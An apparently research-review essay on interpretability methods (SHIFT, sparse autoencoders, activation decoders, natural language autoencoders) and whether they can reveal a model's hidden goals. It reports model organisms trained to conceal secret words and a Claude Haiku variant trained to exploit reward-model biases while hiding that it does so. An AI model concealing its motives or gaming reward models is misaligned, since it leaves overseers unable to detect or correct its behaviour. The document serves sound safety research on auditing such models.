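A few words carry most of the information about gender in a biography. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a method that takes much less work than SHIFT. It deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the ambiguous biographies and fits an ordinary probe to what remains. With activations from an early layer, this probe predicted profession with 93.7% accuracy on balanced biographies, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT. Its accuracy was 86.5% with the layer used in the original experiment.

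The post also tests which of the features removed in SHIFT account for its benefit. Ten of the 55 came from the model's first stage, which represents single words without their context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst of the four groups. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group. So most of the benefit was available from features that do little more than recognise words.

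The post concludes that the biographies are a poor test, which leaves open whether SHIFT is a poor method. Deleting words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem. SHIFT starts from whatever features influence the classifier, so it could reveal a misleading pattern that nobody suspected. In this experiment the researchers built the pattern into the data themselves, so the result does not show how often SHIFT would reveal an unsuspected one.

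Later tests are larger but often give some of the answer away. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with a language model that judges the features, and applies the test to the larger model Gemma-2-2B as well. *SAEBench* (2025) turns the task into a benchmark score:

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the right label − accuracy before)

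For the original experiment this comes to (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. But the benchmark uses a probe trained to predict the unwanted label, such as gender, to choose which features to remove. A gender probe trained on male professors and female nurses would be the same as a profession probe, so it can single out gender features only if gender and profession differ in some of its training data. The benchmark therefore measures whether an autoencoder has separate features for two concepts, not whether a person could have named them without such data.

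The four kinds of autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M scored between 0.29 and 0.38 on this measure. Their set-up differs from the original experiment's, so the gap from 0.86 is hard to interpret. The standard version scored highest, although two of the others were clearly more stable from run to run. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour the standard version because a strength of zero has a clearer meaning in it.

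*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes the follow-up studies, including one by Casademunt and colleagues, as having promising results but still fairly artificial settings.

### Whether the broad text supplied the separating cases

Marks and colleagues stress that they used no extra labelled data and no extra biographies, but they did use the Pile, a very large collection of general text, to interpret the features. When Marks presented SHIFT as a solution to the hard version of the problem, a reader objected that the Pile contains many passages about female professors and male nurses. Someone who names a feature by the passages that activate it can see that a gender feature responds to women who are not nurses. On this view, the Pile already contained unlabelled cases that separate gender from profession, so the experiment is closer to the relaxed version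 of the problem.

Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have served about as well. Some features respond only to female pronouns, and a person would notice that from biographies of nurses. Those biographies cannot rule out that a feature responds to "she" only when "she" refers to a nurse, but Marks considered that hypothesis rather crazy. He accepted that such hypotheses might become harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour, but saw no fundamental need for data that separates the goal from the proxy.

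The reply has some merit, because gender and profession coincide only at the level of whole biographies. Within a biography, "she" and "ward" are separate words, so a feature computed at each word can respond to one and not the other. Similarly, the coin and the final wall occupy different parts of a CoinRun image, so a feature computed at each position could separate them even on ordinary levels.

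But the reply concerns only the naming. Pythia-70M was itself trained on broad text, the Pile, where gender and profession vary separately. That training favored representing them separately before anyone selected the ambiguous biographies. A CoinRun agent trained from scratch on ordinary levels has no comparable training in which the coin and the wall vary separately. If its later layers combine the two into one signal, a sparse autoencoder trained on those layers cannot separate them.

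CoinRun also suggests that we can't always dismiss the "crazy" kind of hypothesis. A person looking at ordinary levels would have called one direction in the published network a coin feature, but it is uncertain whether that direction also responded to coins elsewhere. If it didn't, its correct name would have been something like "coin next to a wall", which has the same form as "'she' when she is a nurse".

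Marks's argument relies on a person's sense of which descriptions are reasonable. That sense is probably right about pronouns, but, like Lewis's natural properties, it works better for ruling out contrived descriptions than for choosing between two ordinary ones.

A direct test would be to train the autoencoders and name the features using only text about male professors and female nurses, then check whether the final accuracy drops. This would show how much the Pile contributed to those two steps. Removing the Pile's influence on the language model itself would require training a new model on text in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man.

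### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks does not expect SHIFT, as it stands, to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart humans would think them true. The two agree on every statement that people can check. Marks thinks finding the features each classifier uses would mostly be possible, but expects naming those features to fail completely.

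People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" are active on the same checkable statements and promote the same answers. Telling these features apart is therefore at least as hard as telling two classifiers apart by their behaviour.

More text would not solve this problem, though it might for gender. A passage about a male nurse helps because any reader can see that he is both a man and a nurse. Here, the text would need to include a true statement that smart humans believe is false. Even if it did, the person judging the features would share the beliefs that a human simulator reproduces, and would also think the statement false. If the "true" feature were active on it, the person would conclude that this feature makes mistakes and that the feature for human opinion is more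 accurate.

Marks sees two ways forward. One is to interpret a feature by its role in the network's computation, meaning which other features feed into it and which use it. It would be a warning sign if a feature representing how well informed the reader is helped determine which answer a classifier gave, rather than how it worded the answer. But the neighbouring features need names too, and people currently name those by the same method.

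The other is to look for problems in which the unwanted computation is easy to recognise. His main candidate is measurement tampering. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a classifier that predicts what the cameras will show has to track the cameras on every input, while one that tracks the diamond itself should not need to. A person could notice a camera feature without knowing whether the diamond is there. The contrast would be weaker if the second classifier also used the cameras as evidence of the diamond's location, because both classifiers would then have camera features and the person would have to judge how each one uses them.

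Researchers have mostly worked on pairs of concepts that are easier to separate. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* lists pairs such as gender and profession, a review's sentiment and its product, and being Tokyo and being a city in Asia. Its authors knew of no work on pairs like sycophancy and correctness in the models that score a chatbot's answers.

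## Decoders trained on other questions

A person has to name the features of a sparse autoencoder. Several newer tools instead use a language model, called a *decoder* here, that takes activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them in plain language. A researcher can ask a decoder about a concept without collecting labels for it. But how far to trust its answers depends on where it learned what words like "coin" mean.

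### How researchers train decoders

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions about the original's activations. Each training example starts with an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and an ordinary message, such as "What color is the sky?" Another language model writes questions and answers about the instruction, for example that the model's goal is to sail the Seven Seas. The researchers record the original model's activations at layer 15, insert them into the copy with the question, and train the copy to produce the answer.

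In part of the data, the decoder gets the activations for the message but not for the instruction, so that it can't just read the instruction back. The message's activations still carry some trace of the instruction, because the model processes the message with the instruction in its context. Of the 16,732 items in the dataset, 4,670 are about a goal that the instruction gave the model.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of this kind on about a million examples. About 64,000 came from the LatentQA data. Another 336,000 turned existing labelled datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is negative. The remaining 600,000 needed no labelling, because the decoders only had to predict the words before or after the text that produced the activations. All the activations came from the original model, and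 none from the fine-tuned models that the decoders would later be used to examine.

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) do without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of a language model. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

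‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Only the text passes from one copy to the other, so the verbalizer does well by writing whatever helps the reconstructor recover the activation. The finished NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This training uses no labels, but an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the source text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point.

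### Hidden words and planted motives

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a simple test case from the game Taboo. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it. The researchers know the word, so they can score any method of finding it. The table shows how often several methods found the word in at least one of ten tries.

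| Method | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% |
| Start the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", before any play | 15% |
| The same, after three rounds of play | 70% |
| Let another language model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Convert middle-layer activations into word probabilities (one guess per try) | 35% |
| Read the most active sparse autoencoder features (one guess per try) | 35% |

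The 95% is a reason to be cautious about using Taboo as a model of hidden goals. Taboo's hints are meant to reveal the word, whereas an agent's behavior on ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't show whether it is pursuing the coin.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on a later set of Taboo models. They took activations from a prompt that demanded the secret word, a request the models had learned to deflect, and asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle's accuracy was far above chance for a common noun, even though it had not been trained on any Taboo model.

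Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a motive, rather than a word, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor could talk to the model and read NLA explanations of its activations. The audit succeeded if the auditor established that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

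According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, in both cases without access to the data that had planted the motive. Some explanations named the fictional study behind the invented documents. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned from those documents, and its words could have come from memory rather than from the activation. Their source doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it does matter if the result is taken as evidence of what activations contain.

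A null result is also hard to interpret. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned reward models, although it did mention particular biases. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability tools find in models with planted quirks depends strongly on how the quirk was trained in.

### What the labels separate

Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model to play CoinRun as a text game, with the coin always at the end of the level. A decoder trained on the original model is given the fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary levels, and its output is that the fine-tuned model is trying to reach the coin. No state in the game data separates reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. But the decoder and the model it copies were also trained on text about coins in purses and levels with no coin at the end. That text supplies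 both the separating states and the verdicts described earlier.

The remaining assumption is that the player encodes "coin" and "level end" the way the original model did. The player was fine-tuned from the original model's weights, so this is more plausible than for two unrelated networks. It could still be false if training on ordinary levels merged the two concepts or gave the player a new internal signal for its target.

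Borrowed labels can be ambiguous too. LatentQA's goal labels record what the model was instructed to do, so the training data do not distinguish "pursues this goal" from "was told to pursue this goal". The two differ when an agent misgeneralizes. Likewise, the activation oracles learned "true" from statements such as "The city of Paris is in Italy", whose labels fit "true" and "true according to smart humans" equally well.

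### Reading or guessing

The best evidence that decoders offer something new comes from a case where the visible text was ambiguous. Pan and colleagues told a model to impersonate one of 25 scientists and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 saw the whole conversation except the hidden instruction, yet it identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points less often than the decoder did. In one conversation the model mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. When asked about the model's most famous discovery, the decoder answered information theory, which is Shannon's. The activations could carry this information because the instruction had named Shannon, whereas a goal that an agent picked up in training might leave no such trace.

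There is also some causal evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even one. They edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's own activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, so the explanation had evidently captured something that affected the choice, at least in this setting, which the paper describes as brittle.

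A decoder may name whatever usually goes with an input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people and asked a LatentQA-trained decoder about them. When the facts fit the names, the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The target model had learned the shuffled facts, but the decoder was apparently guessing countries from names.

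Another experiment reversed the set-up, so that the decoder had facts about invented people and the target didn't. The decoder still gave correct answers, up to 45% of the time for favourite food. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from facts about those people in the target's activations.

Karvonen and colleagues partly answer this objection. On their own version of the shuffled biographies, an untrained decoder was about 5% accurate, oracles for open models were about 14% accurate, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore extract some information from the models, but most of their answers were still wrong. They also weren't trained to express doubt, so a wrong answer can look as confident as a right one.

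A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question raised or lowered their question-answering decoders' scores by about 10 points. An NLA gets no question, so if it mentions a coin, that is better evidence than a decoder's "yes" to "Is it after the coin?"

But the NLA's training objective doesn't tie words to their meanings. Let s be the operation that swaps "coin" and "level end" wherever they occur in a text, and define a new pair V′(h) = s(V(h)) and R′(z) = R(s(z)). Swapping twice restores the original text, so

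R′(V′(h)) = R(s(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The new pair reconstructs every activation equally well but swaps the two names. Only the starting point and a penalty for drifting from it favour the ordinary meanings. In practice, the explanations seem to keep those meanings fairly well, since translating the explanations into French reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly.

Decoders are less reliable about details than about themes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the true account of an activation with false ones. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions in which one, two or four of its claims had been made false, where chance would give 50%. "Heading for the coin" and "heading for the end of the level" would be a pair of this second kind, because they describe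 the same activation and differ in one claim. More training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased.

In CoinRun, a decoder that guesses will probably name the intended goal, because players in games usually want coins. Suppose a decoder answers "coin" for 95% of agents that pursue the coin and 80% of agents that pursue the level end, and otherwise answers "level end". An answer of "coin" then multiplies the odds that the agent pursues the coin by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while an answer of "level end" multiplies the odds that it pursues the level end by 0.20/0.05, or 4. These percentages are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones from ordinary levels.

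### A check that would decide

An experiment could measure them:

1. Fine-tune a group of agents so that some pursue the coin and others the level end, although all behave alike on ordinary levels. Different earlier training could produce the variety, as it did for Brown and Young's maze agents.
2. Run a decoder on their activations in ordinary levels only. Its own training must not have included these agents or any moved coins from the game.
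3. Fix the question in advance and record each answer.
4. Move the coin and see where each agent goes.
5. Give a language model the same question and a transcript of the ordinary levels, without activations, and compare its score with the decoder's.

The mix of agents matters because a decoder that always answered "coin" would be right about every coin-seeking agent. With five agents of each kind, that decoder would score 50%, and one that guessed at random would get at least nine of the ten right only about 1% of the time. Success would support using the decoder on similar agents that nobody can test by moving the coin.

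None of the studies above included this check, and there may be no published example yet. The audit of the misaligned Haiku model comes close, but the auditor could talk to the model and often got it to show an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, before reading the explanations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closer in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to the language model Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, it might have followed the mark or made a mistake of its own. Another model read the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last mark and estimated which had happened. The researchers then determined which it was by asking the question again without the mark. If Qwen now answered correctly, the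 mark had misled it.

Scores on this test improved early in the NLA's training and then plateaued, and changes that helped on most other tests made no difference here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. The model that judged the explanations also saw 48 others labeled with the right answer, so it could learn from those. A variant without the labeled examples would be a small version of the full check. It would read the activations during the first 30 questions, where the marked option and the correct option coincide, and predict which one Qwen will choose when they differ.

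*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the code's parameters had neutral names instead of "max" and "min". An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit, such as this renaming, would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The cause of the behaviour appeared explicitly in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that did change it.

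This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use activations from states where the goal and the proxy coincide to predict behaviour in states where they differ. However, it is not a direct test of goals, because the behaviours were mostly quirks of single conversations. A goal that an agent pursues at every step might leave a clearer trace.

### Agents without language

None of these decoders could read the original CoinRun agent. Each starts as a copy of a language model, usually the one it reads, and a copy of the CoinRun agent can only pick game actions. Researchers could train a separate language model on the agent's activations, but they would need labelled examples from that agent in states where the intended goal and the proxy differ.

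What a decoder learned elsewhere may not carry over to a network that different, since it hardly carries over between language models. Li and colleagues trained two decoders, one made from Llama 3 and one from Ministral, to read Llama 3's activations. Across six kinds of factual question, the Llama 3 decoder was right 41% to 84% of the time, and the Ministral decoder was right 0% to 20% of the time.
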